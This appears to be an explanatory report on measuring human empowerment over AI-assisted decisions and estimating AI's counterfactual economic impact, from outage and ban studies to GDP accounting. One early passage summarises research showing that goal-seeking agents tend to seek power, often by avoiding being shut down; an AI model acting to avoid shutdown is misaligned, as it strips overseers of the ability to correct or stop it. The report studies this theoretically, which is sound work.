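*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) illustrates why the maximum matters with an agent that has 100 possible actions, 99 of which lead to the same result and one to a different result. If the agent picks at random, the mutual information between its actions and the results is about 0.08 bits. Its empowerment is one bit, because it could choose the unusual action half the time.

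An officer who always agrees with a good AI similarly has a human share of zero, but keeps a capacity of 1 bit per decision if an override would take effect. As with decisive coalitions, the answer depends on the time horizon, and the capacity is zero over any period long enough for an appeals board to reverse every override. Under the strict definition, an officer who never learns what happened to an application also has no empowerment over it, because S′ includes only what the agent can perceive.

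Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They use the definition to prove that, in many environments, an agent pursuing most possible goals would do best by keeping its options open, which often means avoiding being shut down. Their measure is

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, which represents a goal by assigning a score to every state. V*(s) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect starting from state s, when the reward at each step counts for a fraction γ of what it would have counted for one step earlier. E is the average over a chosen distribution of goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

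Suppose the agent can move to any one of n states and stay there, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Its POWER is then n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Its empowerment in those three cases is 0, 1 and 1.58 bits.

Empowerment and POWER can disagree in more complicated situations. In one example from Turner and colleagues, empowerment alternates between two values depending on whether the time horizon is an odd or even number of steps. In another, two starting points have equal empowerment, although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate outcome and a final outcome independently. POWER avoids these problems, and Turner and colleagues note that empowerment might too if it covered the whole sequence of states. But POWER depends on which goals the analyst includes and how much weight each one gets.

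In its basic form, POWER also assumes that the agent knows the best thing to do. Turner and colleagues point out that anyone could choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win. They therefore offer a variant based on the best strategy the agent knows. The same correction matters in the permit office. Some set of overrides would fix all of the AI's mistakes, but an officer who can't tell which recommendations are wrong doesn't know which ones to override.

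### Influence over what people want

A person can also have great influence over things they don't care about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) bases its measure of human power on the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves how this capability relates to empowerment. If people can reliably attain whichever goal they pursue, events must reveal a good deal about which goal that was. The information revealed can't exceed the influence of people's actions, which can't exceed their empowerment. The reverse isn't guaranteed at any step, so people can have high empowerment without being able to attain their goals.

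In one example, an AI assistant can let a person pursue any of four goals or give them a board of seven unrelated switches. Over three steps, the switches offer 9 bits of empowerment and the goals offer 3.7. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches and leave all four goals out of reach.

In another example, a person pursues one of two possible goals and achieves it 90% of the time, and the outcomes carry 0.9 bits of information about which goal they pursued. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing each goal produces the other's result, the outcomes still carry 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

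Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a way to monitor AI systems already in use. It compares p, the rate at which people attain the goal they pursued, with q, the rate at which they would attain it by chance. If all goals are equally likely, the outcomes must reveal at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

bits about people's goals. Suppose there are four goals and each outcome satisfies exactly one of them, so q is 25%. A success rate of 90% guarantees at least 1.37 of the possible 2 bits, and a rate of 25% guarantees none. But a rate of zero guarantees 0.42 bits, because consistent failure is also informative, so a monitor has to report the success rate as well. It also needs to know what each person was trying to do, which many logs don't record. The researchers warn against training an AI system on this measure, because that would corrupt it.

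Records of decisions can't show whether people have lost their influence or just aren't using it. Suppose three officers have each accepted every recommendation from an AI that is right 90% of the time. The first could spot every mistake by checking, the second can't recognise mistakes, and the third can recognise them but works with software that ignores objections.

| Officer | Human share | Capacity per decision | Correct decisions if the officer tried |
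|---|---|---|---|
| Could spot mistakes | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Can't recognise mistakes | 0 | 1 bit | 90% |
| Objections have no effect | 0 | 0 | 90% |

All three officers have a human share of zero. An office could identify the third by measuring capacity, which means entering trial objections and checking whether the outcome changes. Telling the first officer from the second requires a test of skill, such as planting errors in the AI's advice.

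## Estimating what would have happened without AI

Entering trial objections and planting errors are small experiments on one office. Larger experiments can estimate AI's counterfactual impact across many offices, firms or people. Nobody can observe the same office with and without AI in the same week, so researchers need a substitute for the case they can't observe. Their methods differ mainly in where they get that substitute.

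### Random access and random encouragement

The most reliable way is to assign the AI at random, as with the permit office's Monday coin toss. If a ministry tosses a coin for each of its offices, the difference in average score between offices with and without AI estimates the average effect of access. A holdout works the same way, except that nearly everyone gets the AI and a small random group goes without.

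Comparing against a holdout assumes that the holdout goes without AI and that one office's AI use doesn't affect the other offices. The first assumption often fails because people in the holdout can open a rival chatbot on their phones. Some people with access also never use the AI. Both problems shrink the measured difference.

Researchers can still estimate the effect of use by treating access, or a nudge towards it, as a random encouragement. Suppose 30% of officers already use a chatbot, free training for a randomly chosen group raises this to 50%, and that group's average score rises by 4. If the training works only by getting more officers to use the chatbot, the extra 20% must account for the whole rise, so the effect on each of them is

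4 / (0.50 − 0.30) = 20 decisions.

Economists call this estimate a local average treatment effect. It applies only to officers whom the training persuaded to use the AI, and may not hold for those who would have used it anyway or those who still refuse. If the training also taught officers some permit law, the calculation would wrongly credit the AI with the benefit.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) applies this method to customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where some agents with access to an AI assistant did not use it. Using the assistant reduced the share of dissatisfied customers, which was 35% before the experiment, by 5.4 percentage points and raised ratings by 0.18 on a five-point scale. But it had almost no effect on how often customers sought help again within three days, the study's objective measure of quality. Even in a well-run experiment, the estimated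 effect of AI can therefore be large or negligible depending on which outcome is measured.

### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

Most organisations adopt AI without tossing a coin. The usual approach is then difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect on adopters as

(adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before).

If offices that adopt AI go from 68 to 88 correct decisions while other offices go from 72 to 75, the estimated effect of AI is 20 − 3 = 17 more correct decisions. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that the adopters would also have improved by 3 without AI. The assumption fails if, for example, offices tend to buy AI just after hiring an ambitious manager who would have raised the number of correct decisions anyway.

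Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used this method in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, with 25,000 responses in the latest round, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the earnings and hours of chatbot users had changed about as much as those of comparable non-users. The estimates were precise enough to exclude average effects larger than 2%.

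Estimates can also be wrong when offices adopt AI at different times, because a standard calculation partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. Suppose AI raises an office's score by 10 in its first year and by another 10 in its second. In the year when the late adopters gain their first 10, the early adopters gain their second 10, so comparing their gains gives an estimated effect of zero. Newer methods compare each wave only with offices that have not yet adopted AI, but eventually every office has adopted it and there is no comparison group.

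Researchers also need to know when each person started using AI. One study of scientists dated adoption from the first month in which a detector flagged an author's abstract as AI-assisted. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet pointed out that this method can make output appear to rise after adoption even if AI has no effect. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) is a reply to their criticism.

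Suppose an author writes either no papers or two each month, with equal probability, and each abstract has a 20% chance of being flagged. Only a month with papers can produce a flag, so months without papers are overrepresented before the first flag. The author averages 0.78 papers a month before the first flag and 1 a month after it, an apparent rise of 28%. The reply accepts that this can happen, but reports that the association stayed positive in all its alternative estimates and that the same tests found no effect in data from before ChatGPT. It also notes that the original study had warned against reading the size of the association as causal.

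If AI transforms a single country or field, there may be no natural comparison group. Researchers can instead build a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries or fields, with the weights chosen to match the affected one's past. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) compares an archive of mathematics papers with a synthetic version. The two stayed within 2% of each other every year from 2022 to 2025. From January to August 2026, the real archive had 47,127 entries and the synthetic one 42,113, a gap of 11.9%. Of the 15 archives that the method could match well, mathematics had the largest break from its earlier pattern. That would happen by chance one time in 15, or 6.7%, the lowest probability a test with 15 archives can give.

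The method assumes that the old weights would have remained accurate without AI. A change in submission habits or a newly fashionable topic could also produce a gap. Because researchers in other fields use AI too, the gap would at most measure how much more AI affected mathematics than those fields. If AI had raised output by 10% elsewhere and 23% in mathematics, the gap would still be about 12%.

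### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

People who adopt AI early may be more skilled or motivated than others, whereas a sudden loss of access affects all users at once. Studies of such losses estimate how losing a particular product for a particular period affects its existing users, assuming that nothing else changed for them at the same time. Their usual weakness is that people find substitutes.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks over privacy concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, using data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, from the four working days before the ban and the four after. The ban had no significant effect on overall output, although Italian users became about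 a third less likely to close an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day.

Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub since 2017) seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from 23%, a borderline result, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed these users down with faulty answers or distracted them.

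*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, as measured by new projects, code updates and proposed changes. It also reduced the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. The productivity benefits of access were largest for less experienced developers.

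Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to capture work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is plausible, but a longer window also gives unrelated events more time to affect one country and not another. The two studies also used different comparison countries and measured output differently, so the length of the window may not fully explain their disagreement. Evidence from the ban does not establish whether ChatGPT helped or hindered novices in 2023.

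The ban also did not show what programming would be like without AI, because the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard were still available in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location. Checks by Bonabi and colleagues suggest that such workarounds barely affected their results. But even a perfectly enforced ban on one of several interchangeable systems would reveal little about the effect of losing them all.

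### Outages and trading

Outages are shorter than bans but happen more often. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that US stock trading fell significantly across eight major ChatGPT outages. These occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where they did the research, give different figures for the fall. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6%.

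According to Chong, trading began to decline only about 30 minutes into an outage. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders. Trading also fell more for companies that had just released news. Prices moved less during the outages, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading.

Later studies looked at small investors. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) found that their trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages and their number of trades by 6.3%. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (WashU Olin, 2025) describes research which found that the direction of small investors' trades began to follow the sentiment AI found in company information after ChatGPT's release, but that this alignment fell away during outages.

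Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and internet service providers and compared it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which automated programs profit from price gaps and other opportunities. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day and 66% the day after, then rose to 123%. The 82% and 123% figures could be due to chance.

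Over the four days there were about 15% fewer releases, with a margin of error from almost no drop to a 31% drop. The total loss was roughly three-fifths of a normal day's releases, nearly twice the loss on the day of the disruption alone. A study that stopped at the end of the outage would have missed much of the effect. Programs already running traded as usual, with arbitrage at 99% of normal. These traders depended on AI to write their software but not to run it, so measuring only trading volume would have shown little sign of that dependence.

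Outages are not perfectly random. Of the disruptions for which AI companies gave a cause, Wu attributes 19% to overload and 27% to failures at cloud providers. Heavy demand for AI may coincide with important news, and a cloud failure can disrupt other software directly. Wu's main result did not change after accounting for same-day cloud failures.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic took its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US export control directive (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Fable 5 had been available for three days and did not return until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this interruption to compare 297 GitHub developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used an older model, Opus 4.8.

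The share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The data are therefore consistent with either no effect or a substantial one. Projects were already accepting about 93% of the Fable 5 users' changes within a week before its release, so a rise of 4.3 points would cut the share that weren't by more than half.

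Acceptance is also a weak test of quality, because developers had approved their own work in 95% of the accepted changes in a sample that Hua checked. Most Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8 during the suspension, when it appeared in 75% of their proposed changes. The study therefore estimates the advantage of one capable model over another rather than the impact of AI on programming, and only among people who had used the better model for at most three days.

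### Effects on people who do not use AI

Comparing users with non-users gives AI's total effect only if the non-users do as well as they would if nobody used AI. This condition fails when there is interference, meaning that one person's use of AI affects another person's results. Suppose 1,000 freelancers compete for 1,000 contracts a month, and a trial gives half of them an AI system. Those with AI win 600 contracts and the others win 400, so AI appears to raise a freelancer's work by 50%. If all 1,000 had AI, they would still share 1,000 contracts, and the average effect would be zero.

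In a simple model, a person's outcome is

base + d × (1 for a user, 0 for a non-user) + s × (share of people who use AI).

Comparing users with non-users gives only d, because s is the same for both groups. Going from a world where nobody uses AI to one where everybody does gives d + s. In the freelancers' case, the base is 1 contract, d is 0.4 and s is −0.4, so the total effect is zero. When AI helps non-users too, s is positive and the comparison understates the total effect.

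The Danish study contains signs of such spillovers. Humlum and Vestergaard found that even some workers who had never used a chatbot had new AI-related tasks. They also found that employment of young workers was falling in exposed occupations, but no faster at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at others. This is good evidence that the adopters' own use of chatbots did not drive the decline, but it doesn't rule out an effect common to all employers, such as a reluctance to hire juniors while waiting to see what AI can do.

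Some of the Italian programmers worked on the same projects as programmers in the comparison countries. If a French colleague did extra work to make up for an Italian's lost output, the comparison would exaggerate the ban's effect. If the French colleague had to wait for the Italian, the comparison would understate the effect. Hua considers a similar possibility, that displaced Fable 5 users slowed down Opus 4.8 for everyone. Hua points out that this would cancel out in the comparison between the two groups, because both were using Opus 4.8. However, the slowdown would still be part of the suspension's total effect.

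One remedy is to randomise whole clusters, such as towns or local job markets, so that most of the people who affect each other get the same treatment. Researchers can also vary the share of people with access to AI. If they give access to nobody in some towns, half the residents in others and everyone in the rest, they can estimate the spillover by comparing residents without access in the half-treated towns with people in the untreated towns. This works only if little of the effect crosses from one cluster to another, so it suits local services better than stock markets or national elections, where the whole country may be a single cluster.

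### How many people a study needs

Even a perfectly designed trial can be too small. Suppose each of two groups has n people and their outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. If d is now the effect in standard deviations, this gives

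n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d².

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people a trial needs. A holdout can be half the size of a group in an ordinary trial if nearly everyone else is in the comparison group. Cluster trials need more people because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per cluster and ρ is the fraction of the variance in outcomes that is between clusters. The last column of the table assumes clusters of 100 people and a ρ of 5%.

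| Effect in standard deviations | People per group | People in a small holdout | People per group in a cluster trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 200 | 2,380 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 38,080 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 80,000 | 952,000 |

Trials that only weakly encourage people to use AI need many more participants, because the effect is diluted by people whose behavior doesn't change. If a nudge gets only an extra 20% of people to use AI, an effect of 0.05 among those people becomes 0.01 across the whole group, and the trial needs 160,000 people per group instead of 6,400. Data on each person's earlier outcomes can reduce that number. If they explain three-quarters of the variance, the trial needs only a quarter as many people.

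Advertising research shows how hard it can be to measure a causal effect, even with large budgets. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments with US retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval from −50% to +50%, for example, is consistent with a campaign losing half its cost or making a 50% profit.

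Purchases vary so much from one customer to another that small effects are hard to detect. Lewis and Rao report that the standard deviation of customers' purchases is commonly ten times the average. At that ratio, a campaign that raises average sales by 5% has an effect of only 0.005 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 640,000 people per group. Detecting a 5% change in spending caused by an AI shopping assistant would take a trial just as large. Social media platforms can reach such numbers in experiments on their feeds, but few universities, permit offices or independent researchers can.

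### Losing AI and never having had it

Bans and outages measure the effect of taking AI away from people who have adapted to it. In the permit office, that effect is larger if the officer's skills have declined, as in the earlier example, and smaller if the officer has learned from using AI. Either way, the gain over never having had AI is 90 − 70 = 20 decisions.

| Officer's skills after years with AI | Score if the AI is withdrawn | Loss from withdrawal | Gain over never having had AI |
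|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Unchanged | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Better | 80 | 10 | 20 |

The loss from withdrawal measures dependence. It equals the gain over never having had AI plus any loss of skill, or minus any improvement.

Evidence on how AI use affects people's skills is mixed. Wu cites a study in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when the assistant went down. An outage study of those agents would have found little effect from the AI, even though it had made them faster. By contrast, Bonabi and colleagues cite an experiment in which learners who had practised with a language model did significantly worse than a control group once they lost access to it.

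How people use AI may explain part of the difference. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with a random group using AI. All the students then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. The AI group scored higher on both tests, though its advantage was smaller after a week. The gains lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them. The experiment covered only one essay, so it doesn't measure how years of using AI in either way affect skills.

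Offices also adjust their staffing to AI. An office that bought AI instead of employing a second officer can't hire and train one immediately, so the loss depends on how long the AI is gone. During an hour's outage, staff may postpone the work. After a month, work has piled up because the office lacks the people and skills to do it without AI. Over several years, the office could rebuild most of its earlier capacity.

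Researchers should use the never-adopted baseline to estimate how much AI has contributed, and withdrawal to test whether people could still manage without it. Gradual disempowerment is mainly about whether people could still manage. But a one-day outage of one product is a mild test, and a long withdrawal of every AI system from a hospital or a tax office could do serious harm.

As AI adoption spreads, it becomes harder to estimate what would have happened if AI had never been adopted. A holdout group, kept from using AI since before its members had ever tried it, would show how people perform without it. But its members would still have employers, teachers and competitors who use AI, so the group could not show how a whole society would have developed without it.

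## AI's share of economic growth and income

A whole country has no control group, so most estimates of AI's share of economic growth start from the national accounts. Estimates for the United States differ widely. *Data center investment drives US economy growth* (Hill, 2025) describes a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in information processing equipment and software produced 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that growth without those categories would have been 0.1% at an annual rate. Yet Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo. Much of the disagreement is about imports.

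### Investment, imports and the missing AI line

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians calculate it mainly from what people spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

If a US company buys a $100,000 server made in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $100,000 and US GDP doesn't change. The GDP formula subtracts imports to remove the foreign production included in investment, so the subtraction doesn't mean that imports harm the economy.

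Economists work out how much a category contributed to growth by multiplying its size by its growth rate. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, use a formula whose main term is

contribution ≈ share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × growth during the quarter.

A category that makes up 3% of GDP and grows by 5% in a quarter contributes about 0.03 × 4 × 5, or 0.6 percentage points, to annualized GDP growth. The 4 converts quarterly growth to an annual rate. The full formula also has a smaller second term that corrects for compounding.

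Soto and colleagues add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Trade statistics don't show whether imported computers went to data centres or households, so the researchers count only a fraction of these imports, based on the relative amounts of capital and consumer goods in overall trade.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* attributes 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, or 35%, to AI-related spending, after subtracting 0.45 points for net computer imports. Without that subtraction, the contribution would have been 1.18 points, or 56%. In the previous quarter, the same categories added 0.75 points and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14.

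The first-quarter figure also changed. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives the Fed staff's estimate of AI's contribution as 0.63 percentage points out of 1.6, or 39%. Revisions to official data probably explain the difference. AI's contribution rose from 0.63 to 0.73 points, but its share fell because the estimate for the rest of the economy rose more, from 0.97 to 1.37 points.

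All these figures are approximations, because the US accounts have no line for AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that even the detailed tables behind GDP, which distinguish three kinds of blade for powered circular saws, have no product category for AI alone. Computer equipment includes ordinary office machines, and power facilities also supply factories. Soto and colleagues leave out communications equipment, which covers both data-centre networking gear and mobile phones.

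Other economists have drawn the boundaries differently. Knightley, at the bank ING, tried three definitions for the year to the second quarter of 2026 in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga used two approaches for 2025 in a Bank of Italy working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Menzie Chinn published a calculation for the third quarter of 2026 in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

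| Period | Source | What the estimate includes | Share of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Output of technology industries | about 40% |
| First nine months of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Technology investment minus imports | about 20% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | Computers, software, data centres and power, minus net imports | 35% |
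| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | All information processing equipment, software and data centres | 50% |
| Same | Knightley | Computers and software | 44% |
| Same | Knightley | The same, minus net imports | 36% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | Computers and software, minus imports of computers and semiconductors | about zero |

Knightley's broadest definition includes photocopiers and medical instruments, and he settles on about a third. Chinn's result is near zero because AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly offset each other. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, most of which is domestic, so a fuller figure would be somewhat higher. The data he was working with had also changed two days earlier, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, raised growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%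 in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

The 20% share for 2025 looks too high. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology investment net of imports added 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points in the first three quarters, when GDP grew at annual rates of −0.6%, 3.8% and 4.3%. Together, the three contributions are about 15% of total GDP growth over those quarters. The share for the first quarter alone would be −50%, which is meaningless because technology spending rose while GDP fell.

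Their 40% figure is higher because it measures everything technology industries produced, including cloud services from data centres that already existed. But much of that output has nothing to do with AI.

### Official statistics on AI

In June 2026, BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora 2026). In August, BEA's *Digital Economy* page listed several research papers on AI but none of these statistics, and BEA does not appear to have published them by early December.

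Highfill and colleagues, who work at BEA, describe how the agency could build a satellite account for AI, a supplement to the national accounts that collects activity scattered across many industries. BEA would choose the relevant product categories, such as chips, software publishing and research, estimate how much of each is AI, and then use the accounts' tables to calculate AI's contribution to GDP, employment and pay. The second step is the hardest. Trade data mix AI chips with other chips, so BEA might have to rely on commercial data or the financial reports of companies such as Nvidia. Adding the right questions to government surveys would take many years. Britain's Office for National Statistics is preparing its own account and describes its approach in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

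A satellite account would measure how much AI the country produces, not how much lower GDP would be without AI. BEA's account, for example, puts the digital economy at 10% of US GDP in 2022, but GDP would probably have been more than 10% lower without computers.

### The economy without the AI boom

Even a perfect measure of AI in the national accounts would not give its counterfactual impact. Suppose a company builds a data centre instead of a warehouse, at the same cost and with the same builders. The accounts will show a positive contribution from data centres and a negative one from warehouses, but GDP is the same as if the company had built the warehouse. Furman made this point about his own 92% figure, arguing that growth would probably not have been close to zero without the AI boom, partly because interest rates would have been lower.

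Some evidence suggests that the AI boom has displaced other investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs. AI may not have caused all of these declines. Knightley links the fall in other technology construction to the end of a burst of building under the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidised semiconductor factories.

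To estimate the boom's net effect, Furman simulated the economy with and without it in FRB/US, a model the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. In the simulation without the boom, spending on computers, communications equipment and data centres stays on its 2015–2022 trend. Actual spending began to exceed that trend in mid-2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 the excess was 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the excess went on imports. In the model, the Fed responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages housebuilding and other investment.

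The simulated buildout raised the level of GDP by a total of about 0.3% after more than two years, or a little over 0.1 points of growth a year. Including the rise in AI companies' share prices, which encourages households to spend more, brings the total to 0.6%. Knightley separately estimates the spending effect of share prices at 0.44% of GDP, but he counts the entire $33 trillion rise in household financial assets since ChatGPT's release. According to Furman, seven AI-related companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies over that time. If AI were responsible for only that fraction of the rise in household assets, Knightley's estimate would fall to about 0.18% of GDP.

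Furman's results are the closest to a counterfactual estimate, but he warns that they come from a single model. Like all the accounting estimates, they also leave out any effect of AI on productivity. A data centre adds to investment in the quarter when a company builds it, whether or not its computers are ever used.

The investment figures are therefore a poor measure of what AI systems do. Executives chose to build the data centres, and investors chose to fund them, mostly because of what they expected AI to do later. Crediting AI with that growth is like crediting the permit office's AI with its purchase price, regardless of whether it made any correct decisions.

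### Productivity from using AI

When a household subscribes to a chatbot, the payment counts as consumption and adds to GDP. When a company subscribes, the payment is a business cost, as Carpinelli and colleagues explain. It raises the AI provider's contribution to GDP and lowers the customer's by the same amount, so GDP rises only if the customer produces more.

Economists look for such gains with growth accounting, which splits growth into the parts due to capital, labour and everything else:

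output growth = capital's share of income × capital growth + labour's share of income × labour growth + TFP growth.

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that remains after accounting for growth in capital and labour. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and grows by 3%, while labour receives 60% and hours worked grow by 1%. If output grows by 2.8%, capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points, labour for 0.6 and TFP for the remaining 1.0.

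Growth accounting has no separate term for AI. A new data centre counts as capital, an AI company's engineers count as labour, and a better way of working with AI raises total factor productivity (TFP), as does every other improvement in how people work. Building data centres can increase output per worker, but its effect on TFP is uncertain because it depends on whether output rises by more than the capital stock (St. Louis Fed, 2026). BEA (2026) published its official growth accounts for US industries in April, but they run only to 2024.

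Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, connects productivity in one part of the economy to the total. If markets are competitive and the change is small,

TFP growth in the economy = Σ (industry's sales / GDP) × TFP growth in the industry.

If an industry with sales worth 5% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, GDP rises by 0.5%. The sales shares of all industries add up to more than 100%, because one industry's sales include the value of materials it bought from another. This double counting is deliberate, since cheaper steel also makes cars cheaper.

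The same reasoning works for tasks, using their share of costs. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years, with an average cost saving of 14.4%. He multiplied the two figures to get a gain of about 0.7% over the decade. Both inputs would need updating, because AI can now do far more than the systems he had evidence about, but the method shows how a large gain on a few tasks can make little difference to GDP.

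The theorem becomes unreliable when changes are large and tasks depend on each other. Suppose a permit officer spends 30 minutes reading each application and 30 minutes deciding it. If AI makes reading 10% faster, the theorem predicts 5% more decisions per hour, and the true figure is 4.8%. If AI makes reading ten times as fast, the theorem predicts 450% more. But deciding still takes 30 minutes, so each application takes 33 minutes and the true gain is 82%.

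The theorem underestimates dependence on AI when it is used to predict the effect of losing AI. Reading now takes only 9% of the office's time, so if reading speed fell by 90%, back to its original level, the theorem would predict an 8% drop in output, but output would fall by 45%.

### Evidence that the gains are still small

Soto and colleagues note that experiments on individual tasks consistently find gains from AI tools. In two of the studies they cite, an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve about 15% more problems per hour, and a coding assistant helped software developers complete about 26% more tasks. Both experiments used tools much weaker than today's AI agents.

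*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of executives in four countries, found that more than 80% of firms reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

The effect on the whole economy is smaller still. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, another Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI has so far had only small effects on aggregate productivity. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to factors that came before generative AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* reports that total factor productivity growth, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, averaged 1.11% a year from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025,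 compared with a historical average of 1.23%.

TFP might have grown even more slowly without AI, so a slowdown doesn't prove that AI had no effect. Comparing industries can help. Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information and finance. An effect of AI should have widened this gap, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady over time.

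In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, BEA researchers Highfill and Samuels (2026) used difference-in-differences on industry data. Their main model linked AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs. For this model, they assumed that AI began to affect the economy in 2022, a date BEA's *Research Spotlight* traces to a rise in Google searches. The results were less robust under different assumptions about timing.

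Several things could explain why AI improves performance on individual tasks but total productivity shows little gain. Many firms barely use AI, and those that do may be held up by steps that AI doesn't speed up. Companies may need years to reorganise their work. The data may also miss some gains. In many services, statisticians infer output from revenue, so if AI lets a law firm do the same work for a lower fee, measured output can fall. The evidence therefore supports a small effect on measured productivity up to mid-2026, but it is much weaker on how AI has affected the goods and services people receive.

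### AI as a share of income

"AI's share of GDP" could also mean the share of national income that goes to AI. Economists call this a factor share, and usually divide income between labour and capital. Neither category is a good fit for AI, because nobody pays the AI system itself. A subscription fee goes to the AI company, which uses it to pay staff, data-centre owners, electricity suppliers and shareholders. The national accounts record all of this as income from labour or capital.

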